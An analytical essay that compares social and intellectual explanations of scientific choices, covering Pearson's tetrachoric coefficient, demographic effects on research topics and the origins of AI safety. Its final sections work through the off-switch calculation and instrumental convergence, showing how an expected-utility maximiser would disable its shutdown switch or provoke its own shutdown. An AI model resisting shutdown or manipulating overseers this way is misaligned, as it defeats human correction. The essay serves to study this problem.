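Pearson and Yule both wanted a single number to measure how closely two yes-or-no characteristics go together. Suppose someone sorts 100 pairs of fathers and sons by eye colour. In 40 pairs both have dark eyes (a), in 10 only the father does (b), in 10 only the son does (c), and in 40 neither does (d). If fathers' and sons' eye colours were unrelated, there would be about 25 pairs of each kind.

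Yule's coefficient, which he called Q and published in 1900, compares the product of the two matching counts with the product of the two mismatched ones:

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) = (1,600 − 100) / (1,600 + 100) = 0.88

The phi coefficient scores dark eyes as 1 and light eyes as 0, and then applies the ordinary formula for correlation. This amounts to dividing ad − bc by the square root of the product of the four totals, which here are 50 dark-eyed fathers, 50 light-eyed fathers, 50 dark-eyed sons and 50 light-eyed sons:

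phi = 1,500 / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.60

Pearson's coefficient, also from 1900 and now called tetrachoric, assumes that a continuous quantity underlies the categories. Everyone has some amount of pigment, and "dark" means that the amount is above a cut-off. Pearson assumed that the hidden amounts in fathers and sons together follow a normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. He then calculated how strongly the amounts would have to be correlated to produce the observed counts.

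In this example half the fathers and half the sons have dark eyes, so both cut-offs lie at the average. The share of pairs above both cut-offs is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π), where r is the hidden correlation and arcsin(r) is in radians. Setting this share to 0.40 gives arcsin(r) = 0.94, so r = 0.81. For other cut-offs there is no such short formula, and Pearson had to find r from a long series of terms.

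The same four counts therefore give 0.88, 0.60 or 0.81, and mathematics alone does not determine which is best. Yule (1912), in *On the Methods of Measuring Association Between Two Attributes*, required any such coefficient to be zero when the two characteristics are independent, to stay between −1 and 1, and to rise with the association when the totals stay the same. He considered any formula that meets these conditions legitimate, and thought the choice should depend on such things as ease of calculation and simplicity of meaning. This leaves more room for a social explanation than Newton's law of gravity did.

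### Yule's objections

Yule was thinking about medicine as well as heredity. The table could equally describe an epidemic in which 40 of 50 vaccinated patients recover but only 10 of 50 unvaccinated patients do. If there were 19 times as many vaccinated patients and the vaccine worked just as well, the counts would be 760, 190, 10 and 40. Now suppose the disease were also milder, with 11 times as many recoveries for each death in both groups. The counts would be 8,360, 190, 110 and 40. Yule worked out the coefficients for tables with these proportions:

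| Counts (a, b, c, d) | Q | Phi | Tetrachoric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 10, 10, 40 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 760, 190, 10, 40 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| 8,360, 190, 110, 40 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.58 |

Only Q stays the same, which Yule thought a doctor would want, because treating more patients does not make a treatment better or worse. The choice of measure also mattered for real epidemics. Phi was 0.48 for smallpox patients in Sheffield, 0.41 in two London hospitals and 0.23 in Leicester, which made vaccination look least effective in Leicester. The corresponding values of Q were 0.90, 0.80 and 0.86, which put Leicester second.

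Yule also objected to the hidden variables. Pearson had applied his coefficient to smallpox by treating recovery and death as two parts of a continuous scale labelled "Strength to resist small-pox when incurred". Yule replied that the patients who had died were "all equally dead". Even if there were such a scale, four counts could not show whether it followed a normal distribution.

Pigment does vary by degrees, so eye colour suited Pearson's method better. His data included eight shades of eye colour, which made it possible to test his assumption. If it were right, the coefficient should be about the same wherever one drew the line between light and dark. Yule tried 16 combinations of dividing lines for fathers and sons and got values from 0.27 to 0.58. Pearson had published 0.55, close to the top of that range.

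Pearson already had reason to doubt the assumption. In the paper that introduced the coefficient, he calculated it for the heights of fathers and sons and found that its value changed with where he divided the heights, by more than he could attribute to sampling error. He admitted that he would hardly find a variable more likely than height to be normally distributed. Yule complained that Pearson ignored this warning in his next paper, on coat colour in horses and eye colour in people.

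### Why Pearson wanted hidden variables

In that next paper Pearson explained that many characteristics of living things are easy to observe but very hard to measure. Statisticians could already calculate the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights, and he wanted to know how strongly relatives resemble each other in these other characteristics too. A correlation between hidden amounts of eye pigment would be on the same scale as the correlation for height, provided the assumption held, but a value of Q or phi for eye colour would not. Later work on tables with more than four cells also used examples from heredity. *On the Theory of Contingency* mentions the coat colours of related horses and dogs.

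Pearson insisted that the hidden correlation was the real one. When the anthropologist Franz Boas proposed the phi coefficient in 1909, Pearson replied that it was "not a true correlation". Yule pointed out that Pearson's own 1904 paper on Mendelian inheritance had in effect used it.

A common scale was valuable to eugenicists because they cared most about ability and character, which nobody could measure directly. Pearson studied the inheritance of mental and moral characteristics. In *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics* (1999), the historian Eileen Magnello describes a 1910 lecture in which he used correlations to compare heredity with environment. He gave correlations of 0.43 to 0.65 between siblings for physical traits such as height and eye colour, and correlations of 0.00 to 0.11 for pairs such as a mother's employment and her child's weight. He concluded that the influence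 of environment was less than a fifth of that of heredity. The comparison only makes sense if a correlation for eye colour, which he could classify but not measure, means the same as a correlation for weight.

Magnello reports that MacKenzie called the tetrachoric coefficient a social institution that Pearson's school needed for its eugenic work. According to MacKenzie, Yule had no such programme and could do without hidden variables. This would explain why Pearson kept using an assumption that had failed his own test. But it does not explain why he used the coefficient to study smallpox and diphtheria antitoxin, where the question was whether a treatment worked.

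An interest in heredity also does not have to come from eugenics. Natural selection can change a species only if offspring inherit their parents' traits, so a biologist studying evolution needs to know how strongly traits are inherited. Eugenics and evolutionary biology gave Pearson the same reason to want the coefficient, so we cannot tell from his choice of formula which one motivated him.

If MacKenzie is right, people can take up a theory because it serves a purpose they already have. Someone who accepts the formal-lineage explanation of AI safety therefore still has to ask why the field's founders found the theory of rational agents attractive.

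### Fisher and Bateson as counterexamples

Edwards thought MacKenzie's account failed for Fisher, who was a committed eugenicist and took over Pearson's chair of eugenics in 1933. While still an undergraduate, Fisher published the method of maximum likelihood, which estimates an unknown quantity by the value that makes the observed data most probable. MacKenzie conceded that eugenics could not in general explain what was new in Fisher's statistics. But he still used it to explain Fisher's choice of career, arguing that a degree in mathematics and physics gave Fisher little reason to take up statistics and genetics. Edwards replied that Fisher had loved natural history since school, where he spent his mathematics prizes on books including Darwin's works in 13 volumes, and that Fisher's eugenics grew out of his science.

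Fisher's case is strong evidence against the general claim that eugenics shaped the content of statistics, because he supported eugenics but it did not shape his statistical work. It is not evidence against the narrower claim about Pearson's coefficient. Edwards explained Fisher's achievements by saying that he was "very, very clever". That may explain why Fisher solved problems that other people could not, but not why he chose those problems.

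Edwards noted that MacKenzie became cautious when discussing Pearson himself. MacKenzie called Pearson's intellectual position unique and concluded only that there was "an instance of a 'match' of beliefs and social interests". A match means that the beliefs would have served the interests of Pearson's class, not that he held them for that reason. Most British professionals belonged to the same class but never invented a statistical coefficient. MacKenzie answered that exceptional people can reveal more than average ones.

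Edwards compared the sociologist's difficulty to a problem in genetics. Someone who asks the pupils of a boys' school about their families, and counts the pupils themselves, will overestimate the proportion of boys in the population. Edwards used this example to illustrate the bias of observers, but it also applies to MacKenzie's choice of cases. A historian who studies Galton, Pearson and Fisher will find eugenics in each case, because all three were eugenicists. Yule, who was not, is therefore a more informative case than another eugenicist would be.

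MacKenzie and Barnes also attributed Pearson's quarrel with the Mendelians to social interests, but *The Dimensions of Scientific Controversy* (1989) questions this explanation. The leading Mendelian, William Bateson, was hostile to eugenics. Barnes traced this hostility to the interests of a traditional order based on land, the countryside and scripture, though Bateson owned no land and was an agnostic. The explanation is also hard to extend to the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, Pearson's closest ally, who had his own long dispute with Bateson.

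In his 1981 book, MacKenzie gave more weight to the different skills the two sides had acquired in their training. Historians can check a person's training more easily than his interest in the traditional order, because biographies record what people studied. The emphasis on skills also brings MacKenzie closer to the internalists, because a mathematician who prefers mathematical methods may be protecting the value of his training, but he is also using what he knows.

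### Pearson's two laboratories

Magnello studied the daily work of Pearson's laboratories. Pearson ran a Biometric Laboratory, which applied statistics to living things, and in February 1907 he also took charge of Galton's eugenics office, which became the Eugenics Laboratory. His letters show that he did not want the second job. In October 1906 he told Galton that he felt "great hesitation" about taking any initiative there, and he thought his own methods were too slow for the work Galton wanted. A year after taking over, he offered to step aside. He wrote that he would turn to astronomy if both eugenics and biometry closed down.

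The Eugenics Laboratory used correlation coefficients, but it relied mostly on other methods. Its staff drew up family pedigrees covering four or five generations, and by April 1908 they had nearly 400 pedigrees of albinism alone. They also compared death rates as insurance companies do. In 1910 W. Palin Elderton and Sidney Perry compared deaths among treated tuberculosis patients with the number expected at the general population's death rate. They found that even patients treated at an early stage had died about four times as often as the general population.

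The laboratories had separate funds and journals, and Pearson's 1912 plans for a shared building put them at opposite ends of the same floor. Magnello counts 49 papers by Pearson on eugenics, about 9 per cent of his publications. (Her text gives "0.09%", which appears to be an error because it would imply more than 50,000 publications.) She concludes that social class explains very little of his career and that institutions and the people he met explain much more.

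Magnello thinks Weldon influenced Pearson most. *Karl Pearson and the Origins of Modern Statistics* describes how the two men met in 1891 and how Weldon brought Pearson statistical questions about evolution the next year. Nearly 1,000 of their letters survive, including those of Weldon's wife. Pearson had reacted cautiously to Galton's book on inheritance in 1889, and he did not give it more credit until 1934.

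This evidence refutes the idea that Pearson's laboratories were a single enterprise in which statistics served eugenics, and it makes it unlikely that eugenics alone brought him into statistics. It is much less informative about the tetrachoric coefficient. Pearson published that in 1900, more than six years before he took over the Eugenics Laboratory, so how he divided the work after 1907 cannot show why he invented it. He could also be reluctant to run a laboratory without being reluctant about eugenics, as his 1910 lecture on heredity and environment shows.

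Magnello answers MacKenzie that the tetrachoric coefficient was suitable only for continuous, normally distributed variables with a linear relationship, and that many of the variables Pearson studied did not qualify. For true divisions, such as vaccinated and unvaccinated, the Eugenics Laboratory used phi. These are good rules, but Pearson did not always follow them. He applied the tetrachoric coefficient to vaccination in 1900, and Yule showed that Pearson's eye-colour data did not fit the assumption behind it. Magnello also lists the coefficient among the biometric methods that the Eugenics Laboratory borrowed.

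The laboratories were not completely separate either. Magnello counts the series *Studies in National Deterioration* among the eugenics publications, but the Legacies of Eugenics project's *Biometric Laboratory publications* lists it under the Biometric Laboratory. Forster's *Karl Pearson and the History of Eugenics at UCL* examines the second number in the series, Pearson's 1907 study of tuberculosis. MacKenzie had used tuberculosis as an example of "biometric eugenics", in which the school used its statistics to argue for the importance of heredity.

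Pearson's politics may have influenced his conclusions more than his formulas. *Karl Pearson and eugenics* analyses a study he co-wrote on Jewish immigrant children and finds careless and far-fetched inferences that his eugenics and British nationalism could have encouraged. These inferences do not show that politics affected the method, because a scientist can misuse a sound method for political reasons.

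### Are interest explanations circular?

In 1981 the sociologist Steve Woolgar raised a more general objection to interest explanations. Nobody can observe an interest directly. If a historian infers Pearson's interest from his choice of coefficient and then uses that interest to explain the choice, the explanation is circular. A historian could invent an interest to fit any choice this way. Anyone who makes similar claims about AI safety's founders also has to answer this objection.

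MacKenzie replied the same year in *Interests, Positivism and History*. He defended claims about interests as ordinary historical hypotheses that evidence can correct. Pearson's lectures show, independently of how he measured association, that he wanted to establish the strength of heredity. There is less independent evidence that he wanted this because of his class. Yule was also an educated professional, so belonging to that class cannot by itself explain why the two men disagreed.

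The philosopher Petri Ylikoski thinks Woolgar and other critics misunderstood interest explanations (*Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, 2001). In his view, a causal explanation has to identify something that made the difference between what happened and a particular alternative. For Pearson, the question would be why he used the tetrachoric coefficient for eye colour instead of phi or Q. MacKenzie's answer implies that Pearson would have chosen differently without his eugenic aims.

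Evidence could count against that claim, so it is not circular. A historian could look for statisticians of the period who studied heredity but had no sympathy for eugenics, and check which coefficient they used. If they also preferred Pearson's, the study of heredity would be enough to explain the choice.

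## Measured effects of who researchers are on what they study

Historians of Newton, the Weimar physicists and Pearson had only a few people to study, so they could not easily tell what those people would have worked on in a different social position. Researchers with records of thousands of scientists can compare groups instead, and they have repeatedly found that scientists of different sexes and races tend to work on different topics. Most of the differences are modest, and few studies come close to showing what causes them.

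### Women's patents and women's health

In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Rembrand Koning, John-Paul Ferguson and Sampsa Samila studied 441,504 US biomedical patents from 1976 to 2010, using software that labels the subject of a medical text, including whether it focuses on women or men. Koning describes the work in The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*. According to AAAS, the association that publishes *Science*, all-female teams were more than 35 per cent more likely than all-male teams to work on women's health. Koning and his colleagues calculated that equal numbers of male and female inventors would have produced about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12 per cent.

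The difference was smaller for scientific papers. Women's papers were 12 per cent more likely than men's to benefit women. This figure better reflects which problems scientists choose, because a patent also depends on whether a scientist commercialises a discovery, and female scientists were 40 per cent less likely to do so.

These figures are correlations. Job availability, for example, might have led women and men into different branches of medicine. But the difference also appears within narrow areas such as atrial flutter, a heart rhythm disorder that affects both sexes. In an earlier paper, *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (2020), Koning, Samila and Ferguson controlled for disease, technology and year, and found that a 10-point rise in the percentage of female inventors in a research area went with a 1.2-point rise in the percentage of patents focused on women. This makes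 differences between specialities an unlikely explanation, but an area that turns towards women's health may also attract more women.

### Race and research topics

*Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards* (Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues, 2019) studied 157,549 applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using software to sort them into 150 topics by their wording. Eight topics contained 37.5 per cent of the applications from Black scientists, and typical words in these topics included "socioeconomic", "disparity" and "adolescent". Another eight topics, with words such as "cartilage" and "corneal", had no Black applicants.

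Interpreting these figures also requires knowing how often other scientists chose the same topics. *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates* (Lauer, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) reports this for 96,697 first-time applications. Fifteen of 148 topics accounted for half of the applications from Black scientists and about a quarter of those from everyone else. The real difference is probably a little less than double, because Lauer and colleagues picked these topics for their popularity with Black applicants in the same data. Other scientists still wrote nearly 97 per cent of the applications on these topics, since Black scientists submitted only about 2 per cent of all applications.

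This is also a correlation. Black applicants were earlier in their careers than white applicants, and 34 per cent of them worked at the least-funded fifth of institutions, compared with 22 per cent of white applicants. Some scientists may choose to study patients or communities because they lack access to an expensive laboratory.

Hoppe and colleagues mainly wanted to know why the NIH funded 10.7 per cent of applications from Black scientists and 17.7 per cent of those from white scientists. Among applications that reviewers discussed in full, topic choice accounted for about a fifth of the gap, and they suggested that reviewers preferred some topics to others. Lauer, who also worked on that study, and a new group of colleagues found that reviewers scored applications on the 15 topics about as well as the rest, but that the NIH more often assigned those topics to institutes with lower funding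 rates. Once they accounted for this, topic no longer predicted funding. Their result changes the explanation of who got funded, but not the finding that Black and white scientists tended to choose different topics.

Kozlowski, Larivière and colleagues (2022), in *Intersectional inequalities in science*, analysed 5.4 million articles by 1.6 million US first authors. They estimated authors' race from surnames and sex from first names, then compared topics in health, the social sciences and related fields. Black authors wrote unusually often about racial discrimination, Latino authors about immigrants, and women about nursing and pregnancy. Kozlowski and colleagues estimate that if authors over the previous 40 years had matched the US population of 2010, there would have been 29 per cent more articles on public health, 26 per cent more on gender-based violence and 18 per cent more on mental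 health.

That estimate assumes that newcomers would choose topics as existing members of their group do. Kozlowski and colleagues call the estimate coarse and ask for causal modelling. They also found that white authors were the most evenly spread across topics, and concluded that race affects topic choice mainly among minority authors. The even spread is partly a matter of arithmetic, because a large majority cannot be heavily over-represented in any topic. Still, the finding gives little support to the idea that being white leads a scientist to any particular topic.

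*A Double Bind* (2026) reports a similar pattern for sex in the social sciences, using more recent data on 12,945 scientists who held grants from the US National Science Foundation between 2000 and 2019. Men and women had similar success in getting grants. Women were scarcer in high-impact topics and in traditionally male-dominated ones, though the latter is true almost by definition.

### When men's universities admitted women

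Nobody can change a researcher's sex or race as an experiment, but the people around a researcher sometimes change suddenly, and it is possible to measure whether research topics change too. *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research* (Truffa and Wong, 2024) examines 76 US men's universities, including Yale and Princeton, that began to admit women between 1960 and 1990. It counts a paper as gender-related if the title or abstract contains a word such as "female", "woman" or "mother". Before the change, each university published about 4.1 such papers a year, roughly 3 per cent of its output in the fields studied. Three to six years afterwards, each published about 1.8 more a year than it otherwise would have, an increase of 44 per cent.

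Research on women was growing across the country in these decades, so comparing a university's research before and after it admitted women would not isolate the effect of admitting them. Because universities admitted women in different years, Truffa and Wong could compare those that changed their policy with those that didn't over the same period. For example, if gender-related papers rose by 50 per cent at a university that first admitted women in 1969, and by 10 per cent at universities whose policy stayed the same, national trends could explain only 10 percentage points of the first university's increase.

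This reasoning fails if professors who were already becoming interested in gender persuaded their universities to admit women. Truffa and Wong give several reasons to doubt that they did:

- Men's universities were losing applicants, and administrators admitted women mainly for financial reasons.
- Gender-related papers had not been growing unusually fast at these universities before the change.
- Student newspapers' coverage of women's rights did not predict when a university would admit women.
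- The increase was largest at the universities where the share of women grew most.

The coeducation study comes much closer to showing a cause than the studies of patents, grants and articles do. Those studies have no event like coeducation to use, so they cannot separate the effect of researchers' sex or race from everything else that differs between the groups.

Most of the increase in gender-related papers came from men. Researchers who had published at a university before it admitted women, most of them men, each went from writing about 0.05 of these papers a year to about 0.08. Changes in the proportion of women on the faculty explain only 6 per cent of the total increase. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the people around researchers affect their topics than that researchers' own sex does. For AI safety, it supports a social explanation based on the people around the founders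 more than one based on the founders' sex.

Truffa and Wong also have evidence about how the influence worked, which Forman's critics said his account lacked. Course catalogues from 22 of the universities list more gender-related classes after women arrived. At Yale, female students challenged the psychologist Roy Schafer about Freud's views on women, and he published "Problems in Freud's Psychology of Women" four years after Yale began admitting women. In psychology, where students often serve as experimental subjects, the increase was concentrated in experimental papers. Psychologists may have become more interested in women, or may only have found women easier to recruit.

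The result has two weaknesses. The number of gender-related papers clearly rose, but their share of a university's output did not rise statistically significantly. The data were too noisy to detect a rise of the expected size. The growth also came mostly from papers that mentioned women in the abstract but not the title. Many of these papers compared the sexes or included female subjects in research on something else, which is a smaller change than taking up a new problem.

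Similar evidence exists about class, though it concerns business more than science. Einiö, Feng and Jaravel found in *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation* (2023) that people from high-income families were more likely to patent or start firms in luxury industries such as finance, and less likely to do so in necessities such as food. In *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (2025), they used differences in the make-up of Finnish students' peer groups to study the effects of peers. Entrepreneurs who had studied with more people from poorer families were more likely to found a firm that sold necessities, and they earned no more by doing so. These effects were largest among men and people from high-income families.

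### Are the effects large enough?

AI safety's founders gave power concentration very little attention. Suppose, for illustration, that people from another background would have devoted 20 per cent of their early work to it. The table shows how far that share would fall if the founders' background reduced it by the ratios in these studies.

| Comparison | Ratio | 20 per cent would fall to |
|---|---|---|
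| Papers that benefit women, by female and male scientists | 1.12 | 18 per cent |
| Patents for women's health, by all-female and all-male teams | 1.35 | 15 per cent |
| Gender-related papers, with and without coeducation | 1.44 | 14 per cent |
| Share of grant applications in 15 topics, Black and other scientists | 2.0 | 10 per cent |
| Gender-related share of papers, women's and men's universities | 3.7 | 5 per cent |

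None of these ratios is close to the 20 needed to reduce 20 per cent to 1 per cent. The highest is also the least reliable, because it comes from averages that Truffa and Wong give for 1900 to 2015, and most men's universities had admitted women by the time research on gender became common.

Bigger social changes could have bigger effects. Gender-related research grew from almost none of US universities' publications in 1900 to 8.2 per cent in 2015. Truffa and Wong roughly estimate that the growing proportion of women among undergraduates explains 19 per cent of the increase since 1960. Other social changes may explain much of the remainder, but the study doesn't measure them.

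Founders may also have more influence than the average researcher. Koning and colleagues found that more female inventors led to more patents focused on women only where women headed the teams. A field's founders choose their own problems and attract people who share their interests, so a modest initial preference could grow into near-total neglect of everything else. But a modest initial preference for the theory of rational agents could grow in the same way, so this possibility does not favour the social-position explanation over its rival.

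### From large populations to a dozen people

These figures are all averages over large groups, but perhaps a dozen people founded AI safety. Suppose each founder had a 10 per cent chance of making power concentration a main subject, and someone from another background would have had a 20 per cent chance, a difference about as large as the one in the NIH data. The chance that none of the twelve founders would take up the subject is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent. For twelve people from the other background, it is 0.8¹², or 7 per cent. The founders would be about four times as likely to neglect the subject, which is a reason to take the social-position explanation seriously.

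The calculation assumes that the twelve chose independently, but the founders read and argued with one another, so there were fewer than twelve separate choices. With only four, the chance of neglect would be 66 per cent for the founders and 41 per cent for the other group, a ratio of just 1.6. With the 35 per cent difference found for patents, the gap would be smaller still. If people of the founders' background were also more likely to learn the theory of rational agents, part of any difference between the groups would be due to the theory.

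Even a well-established average effect cannot explain a particular person's choice. If a set of patents from all-male teams includes 100 for women's health, a set of the same size from all-female teams would include about 135, but the figures don't show which 35 are the extra ones. To explain one choice, a historian needs evidence about the person who made it. The MIT professor Linda Griffith studies endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the uterus grows outside it, and The Conversation reports that the disease has affected her life. That is better evidence about her choice than the average for female inventors. The evidence in Schafer's case is stronger still, because both the students' criticism and the paper he later published are on record.

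## The founding of AI safety explained by the theory of rational agents

AI safety's founders left much evidence about their own choices in papers, talks, mailing-list messages and recollections. Much of it favours the formal-lineage explanation. The fullest history of the field's ideas is *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023). On this account, writers before 2000 could only speculate about machines far more intelligent than people. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and Bostrom began to reason about them with decision theory and Bayesian probability, which AI researchers in general were also adopting. This period ended with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Burden et al. mention the online communities and research centres that hosted the discussion, but they explain its direction almost entirely by ideas. They include people who deliberately misuse AI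 only among later developments.

The strongest claim the evidence supports is that the theory of rational agents gave the founders of AI safety a reason to look for danger. They thought of an intelligent machine as one that maximises expected utility. Such a machine has a reason to resist interference whatever its goal, so it could be dangerous even if nobody wanted to do harm. Anyone who accepted this picture could derive the danger with a few lines of arithmetic, while someone who had never come across it had much less reason to look.

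### From economics to a theory of intelligent machines

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave expected utility its modern form in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which showed how to turn consistent preferences into numbers. *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (Amadae, 2018) gives the example of a traveller choosing between a certain trip to Singapore and a lottery ticket with a 20 per cent chance of London and an 80 per cent chance of Cairo. Suppose she likes London best and Cairo least, and we give them utilities of 1 and 0. If she likes the ticket as much as the trip to Singapore, then Singapore has a utility of 0.2. The same method gives a number to every other outcome. The theory's conditions require a person's choices to be consistent but do not restrict what she may want. If her choices meet these conditions,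 she acts as if she were maximising expected utility.

AI researchers needed a definition of intelligence, and many of them took it from the theory of rational agents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell traces this theory from the seventeenth century to von Neumann and Morgenstern. He and Peter Norvig also wrote the textbook that taught many students to think of AI as the design of rational agents.

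The German computer scientist Marcus Hutter took the idea to its mathematical limit. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, a paper from April 2000, described an ideal agent that he later called AIXI. The agent and its environment exchange signals in cycles. In each cycle the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. If the agent knew its environment, it could simply choose the policy (its rule for acting) that earned the most reward. AIXI doesn't know, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler ones. Each extra binary digit in a program halves its weight. The value of a policy p is then

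V(p) = Σ w(q) × R(p, q)

where w(q) is the weight of environment q, and R(p, q) is the total reward that the policy would earn there. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value. No real computer could run it, because the full calculation is uncomputable.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's book for the theory of sequential decisions, and Russell and Norvig's for the idea of studying AI as the design of agents.

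### How the founders came to use it

The link from this work to Yudkowsky is weaker. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, the year of Hutter's first paper on AIXI, so AIXI is unlikely to have led Yudkowsky to the subject. By 2003 he was criticising AIXI on a mailing list. His early work uses Bayesian reasoning, as Hutter's does, but this does not show that he took anything from Hutter.

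In the 2008 essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky describes how he became convinced of the danger. In 2001 he had recommended "Friendly AI", meaning AI that benefits humanity, mainly as a precaution. He didn't yet know whether a superintelligent machine could devote itself to something as pointless as making paperclips. Then he tried to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced a particular outcome. He compared this effect with natural selection and human intelligence, and saw all three as "optimization processes", which steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes.

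He now pictured an intelligent machine as a model that connected actions with outcomes, plus a utility function that ranked the outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machine would steer the future toward different outcomes. He concluded that an AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity, and that he had missed this for six years.

This is better evidence for the formal-lineage explanation than a resemblance between two theories would be. Yudkowsky's sex, race and class background were the same before and after he changed his mind, so they cannot explain the change by themselves. But he warned that he was unsure of the order of these events, or even the year. He also credited a story and a reader's question about his earlier work, not a textbook. He was already working on Friendly AI, so the theory explains why he came to believe in the danger better than why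 he took up the problem.

The debt to economics is much clearer in the work of Steve Omohundro, an American AI researcher. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that machines able to improve themselves would converge on a design from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. He gave the reason in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere it likes better. Omohundro credited von Neumann and later economists with the theorem that an agent is vulnerable to such losses unless it acts as an expected-utility maximiser. A machine that could rewrite itself would want to remove these weaknesses, so it would become more like a rational agent.

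*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007; published in a conference volume in 2008) argued that machines with harmless goals could still behave harmfully. Omohundro also identified his sources unusually directly. His slides for *Minds Making Minds* (Omohundro, 2011) present rational agents as von Neumann's idea, then list Russell and Norvig's approach to AI and Hutter's work. He prepared these slides four years after the paper, so they may make the development of his ideas look more direct than it was, but the 2008 talk already credits von Neumann.

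Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credited Omohundro with two pioneering papers and developed their idea under the name "instrumental convergence". He argued that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged and acquiring resources. He was more cautious than Omohundro about rationality. He pointed out that an agent has little to gain from correcting its inconsistent beliefs if it never expects to meet anyone who could exploit them.

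In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) then turned the argument into a mathematical problem. They called a machine "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. A footnote defines rational agents as von Neumann and Morgenstern did, and the paper cites Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky for the claim that almost all such agents would resist changes to their goals. Yudkowsky was also one of the paper's four authors. His institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced the paper in October 2014 in *New paper*.

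By then, ideas from AI safety were also entering the teaching of rational agents. Commenters in the LessWrong thread *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* noted that the 2009 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook cites Yudkowsky and mentions Omohundro. A researcher who learned about rational agents from that edition and then worried about misalignment may have learned the worry from it too, so their case is not evidence that the theory leads people to the problem on their own.

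### The off-switch calculation

The central argument needs very little mathematics. Suppose a machine will finish its task with probability 0.9 if it keeps running. There is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off first, and then nobody finishes the task. Count success as 1 and failure as 0. The machine's expected utility is:

- With the switch working: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- With the switch disabled: 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.90

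A machine that maximises expected utility will therefore disable the switch if doing so carries no penalty. This holds whether the task is winning at chess or curing a disease. If success were worth 50 instead of 1, the expected utilities would be 36 with the switch working and 45 with it disabled, so the machine would make the same choice. In general, a machine with probability p of success and probability s of being switched off compares p(1 − s) with p, and p is larger whenever both probabilities are above zero.

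Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, made the same argument in words. A chess robot that values only winning has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival, because it can't win games once it is unplugged. Roboticists overlook this when they tell nervous onlookers that they can always unplug a machine.

The result holds for nearly every task, but not all. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) considers machines whose goal is to be shut down, which would press their own off switches if they could reach them. The result also depends on how disabling the switch affects the chance of success. If disabling it reduced that chance by more than 0.18, the machine in the example would leave the switch alone.

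Soares and colleagues proved that a remedy which rewards the machine for shutting down when someone presses the button causes problems if the reward is too small or too large. If the reward is c, the machine's expected value with the button working is 0.72 + 0.2c. Suppose the machine can disable the button with a little effort, which lowers its chance of success from 0.90 to 0.88. It will do so if 0.88 is more than 0.72 + 0.2c, which is true when c is below 0.8.

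But if c is above 0.9, the machine does better by making sure someone presses the button, because it then gets c for certain. If it cannot press the button itself, it might do something harmful on purpose to make its programmers press it. The easier it is to disable the button, the closer c has to be to 0.9.

Soares and colleagues suggested making the machine indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, which in this example means setting the reward at exactly 0.9. Burden et al. add that an indifferent machine would have an incentive to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements and described the problem as "wide-open".

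The researchers studied the button because it was a small, exact model of a larger problem, and they did not expect anyone to attach a literal one to a real machine. The theory of rational agents helps explain why they chose this problem, since it gave mathematically trained people a question they could work on before any dangerous machine existed. These papers contain no comparably simple model of power concentration, although the same theory could have supplied one.

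### What the mathematics does not supply

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion also assumes that there is a single machine, that its goal is fixed, and that the people who control the switch mean no harm. The table shows what happens when the first two assumptions change.

| Situation | Switch working | Switch disabled |
|---|---|---|
| One machine with a fixed goal | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| An equally good machine takes over after a shutdown | 0.90 | 0.90 |
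| People use the switch only when success would do harm, which the machine counts as −1 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

A machine that cares about the result and not about its own part in it gains nothing by staying on if another machine would finish the job equally well. Omohundro thought that even a machine with copies of itself would usually want to survive, because it would be surer of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what machines will believe, which expected utility theory does not imply.

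Bostrom drew some of his most dramatic conclusions, such as unlimited expansion into space, for a "singleton", a superintelligence without serious rivals. He admitted that the possibility of rivals complicated the argument in ways nobody fully understood. Burden et al. describe the engineer Eric Drexler's alternative, in which advanced AI consists of many services that each do a limited job, but they think general-purpose agents are more likely in the end. Their main reason is that such agents would be more useful commercially, which is a forecast about markets and doesn't follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

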